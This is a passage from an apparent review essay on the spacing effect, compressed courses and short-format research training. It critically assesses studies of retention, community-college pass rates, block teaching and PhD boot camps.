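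Ninety-five students rated the 28 tasks in these studies for complexity, mental demands and physical demands, and their ratings were used to sort the tasks into four groups.

| Complexity | Mental demands | Physical demands | Advantage of spacing (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | 0.97 |
| Average | High | Low | 0.42 |
| High | Low | High | 0.11 |
| High | High | High | 0.07 |

Donovan and Radosevich defined a task's complexity by how many distinct actions it needs, how many choices it involves and how uncertain it is. A simple task might be keeping a pointer on a moving target, and an average one might be recalling a list of words. Designing an experiment would rank very high on all three criteria.

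If the effect really is close to zero for tasks like that, compressing a research programme would do less harm than the memory experiments suggest. Trainees would still lose facts and routine procedures faster, but packing their practice in experimental design into a few weeks would do little extra harm. They still might not keep the skill, because the difference between two schedules would also be small if neither taught people much.

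The review mainly covers whether short rests improve performance on the same day, though, so it provides little evidence about a three-week course and a test the next year. Of its 112 effect sizes, 96 came from tests given right after practice, 13 from tests a day later, and only three from tests after a longer delay. The spacing gap was under an hour in 67 of the 88 cases where the studies reported it. Rohrer and Taylor's students showed no benefit from spacing after one week and a large one after four, so a missing benefit on the day of practice is weak evidence about later retention.

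The complexity result also comes from comparing tasks across studies, and those tasks differ in many ways besides complexity. Murray (2025), who was also first author on the mathematics meta-analysis, tested complexity directly in a doctoral thesis, *Spacing and Task Complexity in Mathematics Learning*, by inventing arithmetic procedures with different numbers of steps. In one experiment, 65 undergraduates learned a two-step procedure (such as "add the two numbers, then divide by three") and a five-step one. They practised either in one day or over three consecutive days, and took a test a week after their last session.

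Spacing raised scores from 66 to 85 percent on the two-step procedure and from 50 to 70 percent on the five-step one, so the benefit was about the same even though the longer procedure was clearly harder. There was also no sign of a weaker benefit when the procedure increased from two steps to three. However, Murray planned the sample size to detect the benefit of spacing itself, not a difference in that benefit between procedures. Some of the spaced group also scored close to full marks on the short procedure, which could have hidden a larger gain there.

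Complexity also depends on who is doing the task. Murray describes experiments by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which adults who had never studied calculus learned a calculus rule better with short rests between attempts, while students who knew calculus well got no benefit. Spacing therefore helped the people who found the rule more complex, which is the opposite of what the 1999 review would predict. But the rests lasted only five minutes, so the benefit may have come from recovery from mental tiredness.

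Spacing probably helps with multi-step procedures, and the 1999 figures are too weak to rule out a benefit for more complex work. None of these tasks required people to choose a question or decide what would count as an answer, so it is still unclear whether spacing helps with research judgement.

### Near and far transfer

In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that researchers disagreed about how often transfer happens partly because they meant different things by "far transfer". They proposed nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the training. Three concern what the person has learned and must do with it, and six concern the setting.

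A trainee might learn activation patching in a course on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. She copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes, which helps identify the part of the network that produced it. The table compares two tasks she might do afterwards. She might rerun the exercise on a different model the next day, or, in a job nine months later, design a new experiment on why a chatbot agrees with its users.

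| Dimension | Rerunning the exercise | Designing an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Skill learned | A specific procedure | A general principle, such as ruling out other explanations |
| Improvement sought | Correct results | A better approach |
| Demand on memory | Carry out steps already laid out | Recall possible methods, recognise which one fits, then carry it out |
| Subject | The same | Related, but with different methods available |
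| Place | The course room | A workplace |
| Time | The next day | Nine months later |
| Purpose | Practice | A result that colleagues will rely on |
| Company | A partner and a teaching assistant | A new team, or nobody |
| Form | A notebook with gaps to fill in | A blank page |

Rerunning the exercise is near transfer on every row, while designing the experiment is far transfer on nearly every row. The memory row seems the most important for research. In the exercise, someone has already chosen activation patching, but on the job the trainee has to think of it herself and notice when it would be the wrong method.

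A task can be far from the training in time but near it in almost every other dimension. If the trainee reran the same notebook a year later, that would be a fair test of whether she still knows the procedure, but weak evidence of whether she can design a study. A final project in the last week of a course may require a new design, but it comes too early to test retention.

The spacing experiments cover only part of this range. The residents who operated on rats were tested in a laboratory a month after training and were told which of the procedures they had learned to use. The engineering students were tested after a longer delay and had to use precalculus in new calculus problems, but they were still taking mathematics exams at the same university. Both results suggest that spacing can help people use a skill in a somewhat different situation, but neither experiment tested conditions close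 to those in the right-hand column of the table.

Programming is a useful test of far transfer because teachers have long hoped that it would improve thinking in general. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 539 effect sizes from 105 studies. The average effect was 0.75 (95 percent confidence interval 0.39 to 1.11) for near transfer, to tasks that involve programming, and 0.47 (0.35 to 0.59) for far transfer, to other abilities. Creative thinking, mathematics, reasoning, spatial skills and awareness of one's own thinking all improved, while school grades and literacy improved least.

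A far-transfer effect of almost half a standard deviation is surprisingly large, and some of it probably comes from how researchers set up the comparisons. Effects were larger when the control group got no alternative teaching than when it did another worthwhile activity, so part of the gain may come from engaging extra lessons of any kind. Effects were also larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published.

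These results make it plausible that a coding course helps people write code for new problems, and perhaps reason a little better. They are not evidence that it teaches experimental design, because none of the outcomes Scherer and colleagues list closely resembles deciding which control condition an experiment needs. A research programme that wants its trainees to learn experimental design should have them practise it directly, on several different questions.

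### The case for immersion

Many researchers would say that spacing out training doesn't suit their kind of work. On a hard problem, people have to keep a lot in mind at once, such as the code, yesterday's odd result and a few half-tested explanations for it. After a week away, they have forgotten much of this and have to work it out again. On this view, the best training is long, unbroken work on one problem, and an intensive programme is one of the few places where a beginner can get it.

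Restarting work after a break takes time and can reduce performance. Even with a simple counting procedure, Rohrer and Taylor's spaced group solved fewer problems when it came back after a week than the massed group did in one sitting. *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?* (Leroy, 2009) found that people who had to leave a task unfinished had trouble moving their attention to the next one and did worse on it. If it takes half an hour to get back into a research problem, someone who works on it for 40 hours loses two and a half hours to restarting over five full days, or ten hours over twenty evenings.

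But breaks also have benefits. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined experiments in which people set a problem aside and returned to it later. On average the break helped them solve it, and it helped more when they had worked on the problem longer beforehand. That fits long sessions with breaks better than constant work or short, scattered sessions. But the experiments used puzzles and creative tasks, not research projects that take weeks.

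People argue for immersion mostly because it helps solve the problem at hand, and for spacing because it helps trainees retain their skills. Both arguments could be right, since a trainee who works on one project full time for a month might produce a better paper than someone who works on it at weekends, but remember less of the technique a year later.

Immersion and spacing also conflict less than they seem to, because a programme can keep the project continuous and still space the skills. A trainee could spend five weeks on one question and use activation patching in weeks one, three and five. The spacing trials also give no reason to split an afternoon into short sessions, since the weekly surgical sessions lasted over an hour and often two. Immersion becomes a problem for memory when trainees use each technique in a single burst and never return to it, which can easily happen if nobody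 plans the repetition.

That combination seems the best option, but this is a guess based on experiments with much simpler tasks. In the spacing trials above, people solved short mathematics problems or practised stitches, and never had to rebuild their understanding of a half-finished project. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign trainees to do 200 hours of research in either five full-time weeks or twenty part-time ones, then ask both groups, a year after they finished, to design a study on a question they had never seen.

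## Compressed university courses compared with full terms

Universities often offer the same course both over a full term and in a few weeks. If the spacing effect applies to whole courses, students should remember less a year after the compressed version. Few researchers have tested this, because they would have to find students again long after their last exam. Far more have compared grades and pass rates, but grades mostly reflect what students could do in the final week of the course.

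### Retention after the final exam

The most detailed retention study is *How Much Do Students Remember Over Time?* (Faught, Law and Zahradnik, 2016), from Brock University in Canada. It followed 270 students for a year after they finished one of two courses. Introduction to Health Sciences, a first-year course, was taught over 24 weeks and then again over two. Clinical Epidemiology, a fourth-year course, was taught over 12 weeks and then again over one. Each day of a compressed course covered two weeks of the ordinary one, and both versions had the same instructors, content, contact hours and assessments. Final grades were almost equal, at 76 and 75 percent in the first-year course and 79 and 78 percent in the fourth-year course.

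Students took online quizzes 3, 6 and 12 months later. Each quiz included the same 15 questions, which the student had answered correctly on the final exam, and five other exam questions that appeared on no other quiz. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| Course | Students | Repeated, 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | One-off, 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
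| First year, 24 weeks | 187 | 61.6 | 47.5 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| First year, 2 weeks | 20 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| Fourth year, 12 weeks | 35 | 59.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 | 61.8 | 57.2 | 45.8 |
| Fourth year, 1 week | 28 | 55.5 | 37.6 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 47.2 |

Faught and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between formats and concluded that compressing a course does not harm retention, but their data are too weak to support that conclusion. Murray and colleagues found an advantage of 0.24 standard deviations when researchers changed the timing of practice in real mathematics courses. If the longer course gave students an advantage of that size, a single quiz would detect it about one time in six, with only 20 or 28 students in the compressed groups.

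The students also chose their own format, and the two first-year groups differed. Over half of the compressed class were majoring in another subject, compared with 14 percent of the full-length class, and 45 percent were past their first year, compared with 17 percent. More experienced students might remember more, while students from other subjects might have less reason to use the material again. It's hard to say which mattered more.

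The 39.1 percent score on the repeated questions understates what students knew after a year, because a question counted as remembered at 12 months only if the student had also answered it correctly at 3 and 6 months. On the questions asked only once, which had no such rule, all four groups scored between 46 and 51 percent at 12 months.

The analysis also made the gap between formats look smaller because it averaged the difference over four occasions, including the final exam, where every student had a score of 100 percent by design. Over the three quizzes alone, first-year students in the compressed course were behind by about 0.49 questions out of 15, but the model's estimate was 0.37. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 1.1 questions worse to 0.4 better. The full-length class still got about six of the 15 questions right at 12 months, so the data fit anything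 from a slight benefit of compression to a loss of nearly a fifth of that score.

Another problem is that the quizzes were themselves spaced retrieval practice. Everyone had to recall the same 15 facts on three follow-up quizzes, which graduates of a two-week course don't ordinarily take. The quizzes came at intervals of three to six months, so they may have given the compressed group some of the spacing that its course lacked.

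The study does make it unlikely that compression greatly reduces retention. In the trivia experiment by Cepeda and colleagues, the best gap between study sessions raised recall after almost a year by 77 percent. The compressed class scored 35 percent on the repeated questions, so a benefit of that size would have put the full-length first-year class at about 62 percent. It scored 39. The full-length classes were ahead on the repeated questions at every quiz, and by about 12 percent in relative terms after a year. On the one-off questions, they led by more than ten points at three months and had no lead at 12 months, though a measure based on five questions is noisy. Compression seems more likely to reduce retention slightly than not at all, but this study can't settle it.

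Faught and colleagues also describe Seamon's (2004) study of a graduate psychology course taught in either three weeks or fifteen. The three-week students did significantly better at the end of the course, but three years later there was no difference. This is consistent with compression raising performance at first and then leading to faster forgetting. However, only nine students from the short course and six from the long one took the later test. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more.

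*The effect of scheduling format on long-term retention* (LaFountain, 1995) covers a subject closer to research training. Graduate counselling students took a course in research and statistics, then a follow-up test six months later. The course's schedule made no difference to their scores. Students who had taken related courses before got higher final grades, but their lead had shrunk by the follow-up and was no longer significant. If the drop isn't just noise, final grades were a poor guide to who would know more statistics six months later.

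The longest follow-up with a reasonable number of students comes from a physiotherapy degree at Thomas Jefferson University in the United States. Amabile, Nixon-Cave and colleagues compared two classes in *Front-loading of anatomy content has no effect on long-term anatomy knowledge retention*. Each class had 45 hours of anatomy lectures and 90 hours of dissection. One had the lectures in the autumn and the dissection in the spring, over 30 weeks, while the other had both together in ten weeks. The longer version spaced out the learning, since students covered each part of the body in a lecture and returned to it in the laboratory months later.

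Amabile and colleagues retested students 18 months after their last anatomy exam, using the same 50-question multiple-choice test the students had taken on the first day of the course. The 38 students from the longer course averaged 50 percent and the 34 from the shorter one averaged 53 percent, although the researchers had expected the longer course to do better. Calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in favour of the short course to 1.5 points in favour of the long one. Any advantage of the longer course between these two classes is therefore likely to be small, whereas Brock's result left room for a larger one.

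The two classes differed in more than their course schedules. By the time of the later test, the first class had spent 26 weeks on clinical placements, while the second had not yet had a full-time placement. Amabile and colleagues suggest that clinical experience can make people worse at recalling textbook detail because they start to reason from whole cases. That would have held back the first class, which had the longer course. But treating patients is also a way of practising anatomy, so the placements could have helped that class instead. The second class had also finished anatomy before starting the courses that build on it, so it may have used the material more in its other courses. Only about 60 percent of the first class and half of the second took part.

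Students in both the Brock and the anatomy studies forgot far more than the choice of format could explain. The anatomy students had averaged about 90 percent in their lecture course, but 18 months later they correctly answered only about half of a set of basic questions, compared with a third before the course. Choosing between a ten-week and a thirty-week course will not prevent students from losing most of what they gain.

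### Three American states

Three recent studies of American community colleges, which mostly offer two-year degrees, cover far more students. None tested retention directly, but two of the research teams published detailed results on what students did next.

Li and Xu (2025), in *Efficiency or Burnout?*, used the records of 179,146 students who entered Virginia's 23 community colleges between 2010 and 2015. They counted a course as condensed if it lasted ten weeks or less, instead of the usual sixteen. To deal with selection effects, they compared each student's results in condensed courses with her own results in longer ones. For example, if a student took psychology in eight weeks and English in sixteen during her first term, they looked at whether she did better in psychology than in English, after allowing for how students at her college usually do in each course. Her general ability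 and motivation can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both courses.

This method would still overstate the benefits of short courses if students took the short version of subjects they found easy. Li and Xu checked for this and found that students placed in remedial mathematics were not significantly less likely to take mathematics in short form. The benefits were also similar, though somewhat smaller, in terms when a college offered a course in only one format.

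Students were 2.1 percentage points more likely to pass a condensed course than a full-term one, and 3.1 points more likely to get at least a C. Their grades were also 0.12 points higher in condensed courses, on a scale from 0 to 4. Overall, 68 percent of students got at least a C.

The effects were larger in Tennessee. *Fast Track to Success?* (Matheny, Dell and colleagues, 2025) compared courses of six to eight weeks with courses of 14 to 16, using 3.07 million enrolments at the state's 13 community colleges. It compared each student's results in the two formats and found that condensed courses raised the pass rate by 4.9 percentage points, from 77 percent, and grades by 0.24 points. Withdrawals fell by about half, from 6.5 percent of enrolments.

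Matheny and colleagues then used a second method that depends less on students' choices. They predicted whether a student would take a condensed class from the share of that course the college had taught in condensed form a year earlier. That share might depend on staffing or room schedules, which have little to do with students' ability. This method gave almost the same result, a gain of 5.6 points in the pass rate. Interviews with 44 students also suggested that few chose courses by length. Some didn't learn that their course was condensed until after it had started.

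*Fast, Flexible Paths for Students* (Linden, 2026) discusses these two studies alongside a California study of 2.7 million enrolments that Linden wrote with Kurlaender and Carrell.

| State | Length of short courses | Change in pass rate, in person | Change in pass rate, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Under 9 weeks | +2.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Virginia | 10 weeks or less | +2.8 points | −1.9 points (not significant) |
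| Tennessee | 6–8 weeks | about +5 points for all courses together | – |

In California, the largest gains from short in-person courses were in the biological sciences (10.8 points) and mathematics (8.3 points), so technical content does not seem to be an obstacle to passing a short course. Linden offers two possible reasons for the contrast with online courses. One is that many online students set their own pace, so a faster official pace may change little for them. The other is that short courses may help mainly because students have to get to campus for fewer weeks, so a sick child or a broken car is less likely to end their studies. In that case, the higher pass rates would have little to do with learning.

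### What grades and later courses show about learning

Students in a short course may get higher grades because they learned more, because they had less time to forget the early lessons, or because the teacher marked more leniently. Some instructors in Tennessee did mark more leniently. One told Matheny and colleagues that in condensed courses "your B paper becomes your A paper". Another said that students learn less in the shorter time, so it would be unfair to mark them as strictly. Others marked some assignments as pass or fail because the work arrived too fast to grade properly.

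Li and Xu compared short and long courses taught by the same instructor and still found higher grades in the short ones. This rules out the explanation that short courses have more lenient teachers, but, as they acknowledge, the same teacher might grade more leniently when a course is short. So they looked at how students did in their next course in the same subject, comparing only students who took that next course in the same class with the same teacher.

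The format of the earlier course made almost no difference. Students who had started with a condensed course were 1.9 percentage points more likely to stay until the end of the next one, but their grades in it were only 0.01 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.07. This interval excludes all but tiny differences in average grades, so the null result is much more informative than Brock's. If condensed courses had left students with much weaker foundations, their grades in the next course should have been lower.

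Li and Xu's results call for some caution. A student who finishes an eight-week course in October can start the next one that month, while a student in a sixteen-week course must wait until at least the following term. The condensed students may therefore have had less time to forget, which could hide a real difference in how well they had learned the material. Li and Xu also counted any later course in the subject, whether or not it depended on the first. Even when one course does build on another, teachers usually review the basics.

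The comparison also includes only students who took another course, and students were 3.2 percentage points more likely to do so after a condensed one. If those extra students were weaker than average, they would have lowered the condensed group's later grades and hidden a benefit, but if they were unusually keen, they could have raised those grades and hidden a loss.

Li and Xu report a clear gain in later grades for students from under-represented minorities, but it seems best not to rely on their subgroup figures, which are hard to reconcile with the overall estimate. The estimated gain in earning at least a C in the next course is 4.5 points for minority students and 0.9 points for everyone else, but only 0.5 points for all students together. The overall figure would normally fall between those for the two groups. The subgroup figures may come from a slightly different analysis.

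The Virginia results suggest that short courses did little harm to later performance, but they don't show that students learned more. Students who took a short in-person course were 3.6 points more likely to take and pass another course in the same field. Linden reads this more optimistically, as a sign that higher grades in short courses come mainly from better learning and not from lenient marking. However, that measure rises whenever more students enrol, even if they know no more, and Li and Xu themselves say that extra enrolment explains most of the effect. Among the students who did enrol, pass rates were about the same.

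The other long-term outcomes are mixed and are even weaker evidence about memory. In Tennessee, students who took exactly one condensed course in their first term were 3.0 percentage points less likely to have graduated or be enrolled the following autumn, while those who took two or more were 3.3 points more likely. In California, students who took a short in-person course in their first term were 2.1 percentage points less likely to be enrolled two years later, but had earned about as many credits. Some may have dropped out, and others may have left with the certificate they came for.

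A science professor in Tennessee told Matheny and colleagues of a worry about how well students would do in nursing or medical school after so little time to think about the material. Nobody has tested this on a large scale. In *New Evidence and Next-Generation Questions on Shortened Course Formats*, Valentine argues that results in a later course measure learning only indirectly, and that the field still needs direct tests of what students can do. Valentine wrote the paper for Ascendium, the foundation that funded Linden's comparison.

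### Victoria University's block model

The best-known claim for block teaching comes from Victoria University in Melbourne. In 2018 it switched first-year students from several subjects at once to one at a time, in four-week blocks. The share of students failing first-year science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects fell from 22.4 percent in 2017 to 13.2 percent in 2019, a drop of 9.2 points, or 41 percent. The university announced this result in *41% reduction in student fail rates under innovative new university model* (2022), using figures that four of its own staff, Jackson, Tangalakis and colleagues (2022), reported in *Equity through complexity*.

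This is a large change, and most of it appeared in the first year of the new model. But the university made many other changes at the same time. It set up a separate First Year College, staffed with people chosen for their enthusiasm for teaching first-year students. It replaced lectures with small classes, which The Educator's *Victoria University, Footscray, VIC* puts at no more than 35 students. About 20 learning designers helped teachers rebuild every subject, and students got new kinds of assessment with quicker feedback. University leaders told Jackson and colleagues that the First Year College was critical to the success of the blocks.

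The number of students in the data also almost doubled, from 5,803 in 2017 to 11,236 in 2019, and the number of women in fields where women are a minority nearly tripled. The university might have separated the effect of the blocks from everything else by trying blocks in a few subjects first. One leader proposed this, but the university could not afford to run two systems at once.

The fall in failures is especially hard to interpret because the assessments also changed, and a different test can have a different pass rate. Among students who passed, the average mark rose from 69.4 to 71.2. This may understate the improvement, because students who would previously have failed now count in the average. Jackson and colleagues did not test what students remembered later. Victoria University has since extended the model to every year of study, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Uni fail rate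 falls by 40% with block model*. Because later subjects are now taught the same way, it is no longer easy to compare how well students from before and after 2018 did in identical later subjects.

The results are good evidence that a university can teach technical subjects in four-week blocks without more students failing. They also suggest that combining blocks with small classes, selected teachers and redesigned subjects can work very well, but they can't show how much the blocks contributed.

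### Why the spacing effect hardly shows

Extra weeks add spaced practice only if students return to earlier material, and many full-length courses give them little reason to do so before the exam. These studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to with the laboratory work on gaps between study sessions.

A student in a full-length course might learn a topic in week two, hand in one assignment on it and ignore it until the night before the exam. Her two periods of practice would be a dozen weeks apart, compared with a few days in a one-week course. The longer gap should help her a little a year later, but much less than several well-planned reviews would. Brock's small differences on the repeated questions are consistent with this, but they could also be due to chance.

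The precalculus experiment by Hopkins and colleagues supports this explanation, because moving some quiz questions to later weeks helped students even though the course stayed the same length. A longer course still gives the teacher more room to space out questions this way.

Compressed courses may also have an advantage that partly offsets faster forgetting. Students who take fewer subjects at once have fewer deadlines, and teachers in Tennessee said their students were more focused and finished more of the work. If, for example, that focus raised what students know at the end of a course from 70 to 80 percent of the material, but compression lowered the share of that knowledge they keep for a year from 50 to 44 percent, students in both formats would remember about 35 percent of the material a year later. A researcher testing them then would find no difference, even though compression had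 sped up forgetting.

This could help explain the community college results. It explains less at Brock or in the anatomy course, where final grades were about the same in both formats. Students may also take some of the extra focus from their other courses. One Tennessee student said she put her full-length classes on "the back burner" while taking a condensed one. Neglecting those classes would exaggerate the benefit of short courses in any study that compares a student's short and long courses in the same term. Li and Xu checked for this and found that students' grades in full-length courses were, if anything, higher when they took more of their credits in condensed form.

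Lenient grading and better teaching can both raise pass rates without changing how well students remember material taught in a compressed course. Lenient grading could explain part of the gain in Tennessee, and better teaching probably explains much of the gain at Victoria University. Neither can explain why students in the compressed and full-term versions scored about the same on later tests at Brock and Thomas Jefferson. The same people taught both versions there (or nearly the same, in the dissection classes), and the later test scores did not depend on how leniently an instructor graded.

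Who enrols matters most in the small studies. At Brock, at least 95 percent of students in compressed courses said afterwards that they preferred that format. People who choose to study one subject all day may be better suited to it than the average student. If so, a university that forced everyone into compressed courses would get worse results. In Virginia and Tennessee, older and part-time students were more likely to take condensed courses, but the researchers compared each student's results in the two formats, so differences in who enrolled can't easily explain the higher grades.

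Compression by itself probably reduces what students remember months later by between zero and a quarter of a standard deviation. The upper end is roughly the benefit that Murray and colleagues found from better timing in real courses, and none of the retention studies here suggests a larger loss. But these studies mostly tested knowledge from lectures. The anatomy test was multiple-choice and covered basic facts, and no study tested whether students could design an experiment or write code a year later.

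The students were also still at university. A physiotherapy student who learns anatomy in ten weeks uses it again in biomechanics, in examination classes and eventually with patients. She gets this spaced practice whether her anatomy course took ten weeks or thirty. Someone who leaves a five-week programme for a job that doesn't use the material gets no such practice, and may well forget more than these comparisons suggest.

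## Short courses and long apprenticeships for research students

None of the comparisons between compressed and full-length courses tested whether students could do research. The closest study is *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017), which followed 294 people who began life-science PhDs at 53 American universities in autumn 2014. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a summer bridge programme of four to eight weeks. The study compared them with the other 246 over two years, on 115 measures of skill, publications and integration into academic life, and found no detectable benefit.

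### Scoring research skill from writing

Most studies of boot camps measure what participants thought of the course. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp* (2020), for example, 96 percent of respondents were satisfied, and 96 percent thought the course had improved their research proposal at least moderately.

Feldon and colleagues also used surveys, but they measured research skill by having experts score the students' written work. Each student submitted a research proposal or a report of results, written alone, before the PhD and again at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists with PhDs scored each sample independently, without knowing who had written it. They gave zero to three points on each of 13 criteria, including testable hypotheses, suitable controls, experimental design, data analysis and alternative explanations of the data. Their scores agreed closely, with correlations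 between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the criterion.

These scores come closer to measuring research judgement than anything in the spacing experiments, because the student has to design a study and defend it. They don't cover laboratory or computer work. The paper lists computer programming among the skills that boot camps taught without measurable effect, but it describes no programming test.

The team compared the two groups after one year and after two years, and compared their gains between those points, adjusting for gender. It then repeated the comparisons, also adjusting for undergraduate research experience, ethnic minority status and international status, in case universities had steered students they worried about into the programmes.

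Even if boot camps have no effect, about six of the 115 comparisons should fall below the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. Feldon and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/115, or about 0.0004, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Before this correction, two comparisons in the first analysis and four in the second fell below 0.05, all favouring students who had not attended, but none remained significant after it.

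### How large a benefit the study could have missed

With only 48 attendees, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit on any single measure. The table gives rough calculations, in standard deviations, based on the group sizes.

| Benefit | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| On one measure, for all 48 attendees, before correction | 0.44 |
| On one measure only, for all 48, after correction for 115 comparisons | 0.69 |
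| On experimental design, only for the 22 whose course taught it, before correction | 0.96 |

The last figure is so high because the 26 attendees whose course did not teach experimental design dilute the average. Missing writing samples would raise all three figures for the skill scores, and adjusting for students' earlier scores would lower them somewhat.

A small benefit on every measure is harder to reconcile with the data. If attending had raised every measure by 0.2 standard deviations, each comparison would have had about a one in four chance of favouring the attendees with a p-value below 0.05. On average, nearly 30 comparisons would have done so, but none did. The measures overlap heavily and come from the same 48 people, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds, but it makes a general boost to research ability unlikely. A real gain in one narrow skill could still have gone unnoticed.

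The study also didn't assign students to the programmes at random. Some attended in the summer after their first year, so they may have written their first-year sample before the course, although this doesn't affect the second-year scores. The analysis left out students who had quit their PhDs, so it can't show whether bridge programmes achieve one of their aims, keeping students enrolled.

Feldon and colleagues suggest massed practice as one of two reasons for the result. They cite Budé and colleagues (2011), who found that students learned statistics better over six months than over eight weeks. But the boot camp study compared a PhD plus a short course with a PhD alone, not massed with spaced training, so it shows only that the short course added little that anyone could detect a year or two later.

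The other reason is that boot camps may teach skills in the wrong order. In earlier research, graduate students improved little at experimental design and data analysis until they could use the research literature and frame a testable hypothesis. Students who don't yet have a question worth testing may therefore learn little from a week on experimental design.

A real early lead could also have faded as the other students caught up. Feldon and colleagues describe eight summer programmes in Texas for new undergraduates. Attendees were slightly more likely to pass mathematics and writing courses in their first semester, but two years later the difference was no longer significant.

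### The reply from The Carpentries

The Carpentries, a non-profit organisation that teaches researchers coding and data skills in workshops of about two days, objected to how people were interpreting the paper. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, accepted that spreading the same hours over several weeks would teach more, but defended short workshops because many researchers can't get a longer course, either because they need the skill now or because too few people can teach one.

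Word also argued that the study lumped together programmes with different aims. If some of the 48 students had studied grant writing and others statistics, averaging over all of them could make each programme look useless, through the same dilution as in the table. Word's other main objection was that the students went straight on to a PhD, which teaches much of the same material, so later training could hide the benefit. This is a good reason not to apply the result to people who get no further training. The objection is weaker for PhD students, because a benefit that two years of ordinary training wipes out isn't lasting.

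The Carpentries (2018) then invited Rochelle Tractenberg, a Georgetown University professor with doctorates in cognitive science and statistics, to discuss the dispute. According to Third Bit's *Workshop Benefits* (2018), Tractenberg used Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of knowledge from remembering to evaluating. Short workshops mostly teach the lower levels, while designing and criticising a study belongs near the top. The quality of a participant's hypotheses a year later therefore seems a poor measure of a two-day introduction to Python.

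Word's follow-up data come from a survey of 530 past learners. Of these, 77 percent were more confident with the tools than before the workshop, and 54 percent reported making their analyses more reproducible. The share using the tools daily rose by 14.5 percent, and the share not using them at all fell by 11.1 percent (presumably both percentage points).

Daily use is a sensible outcome to measure for a workshop like this, and people can report it more accurately than they can judge their own skill. But the survey had no comparison group, and many researchers would have started coding more anyway. People who still use the tools were also probably more likely to answer. Software Carpentry, the branch that teaches programming, had earlier described its lack of systematic assessment as its greatest weakness and admitted that "we still don't know what learners actually adopt". The survey only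 partly fills that gap. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* (2025) still says in its introduction that training programmes have multiplied without robust studies of whether they work.

Evidence about the lasting effects of surgical boot camps is also unclear. *The Otolaryngology boot camp* (2022), a review of courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, found benefits over periods of less than six months but described the lasting effects as uncertain.

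### The 2023 consensus

Four contributors to the Carpentries reply, including Jason Williams, later helped write the international consensus on short-format training. By then they took a more pessimistic view. Williams and colleagues described the boot camp study as the most extensive independent evaluation of its kind, and wrote that short courses may work much less well than people commonly realise. (They also described it as a study of training "involving 294 life science Ph.D. students", which could give the impression that all of them had attended a course.)

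The consensus group of 30 specialists from ten countries met online in December 2021 and for three days in May 2022, revising a list of proposals until they agreed on 14. They advise that a short course suits a small update to existing skills, or training just before someone needs it. They also advise that it should not be the only instruction when the format can't achieve the goal, and that people retraining in a new discipline may need more time.

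Their main proposal for getting lasting value out of a short course is "catalytic learning", or teaching that enables people to keep learning on their own. For a coding workshop, that might mean spending less time on commands and more on reading error messages and finding help. The idea is plausible, and Word gives similar advice, but it comes from expert agreement, not an experiment. Testing it would require checking months later whether the learners had kept learning.

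### What PhD students learn from colleagues

Even if a few days or weeks of training add little, the same cohort of PhD students provides some evidence against the idea that research skill simply takes years of doing research. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, scored a writing sample from each student on 12 skills every year for four years, and grouped 297 students by how their scores changed.

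Only about 35 percent of the students improved steadily. Another 13 percent got worse before getting better, and about half stayed at a low level or declined slightly. These were full-time researchers in training, mostly at leading research universities, so time in a laboratory evidently doesn't guarantee better scores. Some of the apparent declines may reflect differences in the type of work submitted, since a student might submit a draft paper one year and a dissertation proposal the next. The share of missing scores also ranged from 31 percent at the first assessment to 57 percent at the fourth.

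The team then looked for features of the laboratory that predicted improvement. In the second year, students reported who took part in each of ten activities, such as discussing ideas in the field, designing experiments or interpreting data. The clearest predictor was whether postdocs, researchers who have a PhD but don't yet run a laboratory, took part in laboratory discussions. Students who reported this had 4.2 times the odds of steady improvement over the four years (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). Having postdocs in the laboratory didn't significantly predict improvement by itself, and neither did the supervisor's participation in any of the activities.

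Feldon and colleagues write that students with active postdocs were over four times as likely to improve, but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 20 percent of students without active postdocs improved steadily, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, or a probability of about 51 percent, for students with active postdocs. They would then be about two and a half times as likely to improve, which is still a large difference.

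Students were also more likely to progress when senior PhD students took an active part in discussions, but only in some years. Between the third and fourth years, the odds of moving to or staying in a higher skill group were 4.5 times as high with their participation (interval 1.4 to 14.6). Only 7 percent of students, or roughly 20 people, made such a move that year, so it seems best not to rely on this figure.

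The postdoc result remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, although the team had tried 78 predictors. It still doesn't prove that postdocs cause the improvement. Laboratories where postdocs join in discussions may have more money or attract stronger students, and a student who goes to more discussions will notice more people taking part. The finding that supervisors had no effect is even weaker evidence. If nearly all supervisors join in discussions, too few stay out of them to allow a comparison.

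Students' own accounts fit the idea that they learn a lot from people a few years ahead of them. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom* (2014), 26 of 32 students named postdocs or more senior students as their main source of technical knowledge. In interviews with 82 students from Feldon's cohort, about half described postdocs as valued mentors, most often for hands-on instruction and feedback.

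### Teaching as practice in research design

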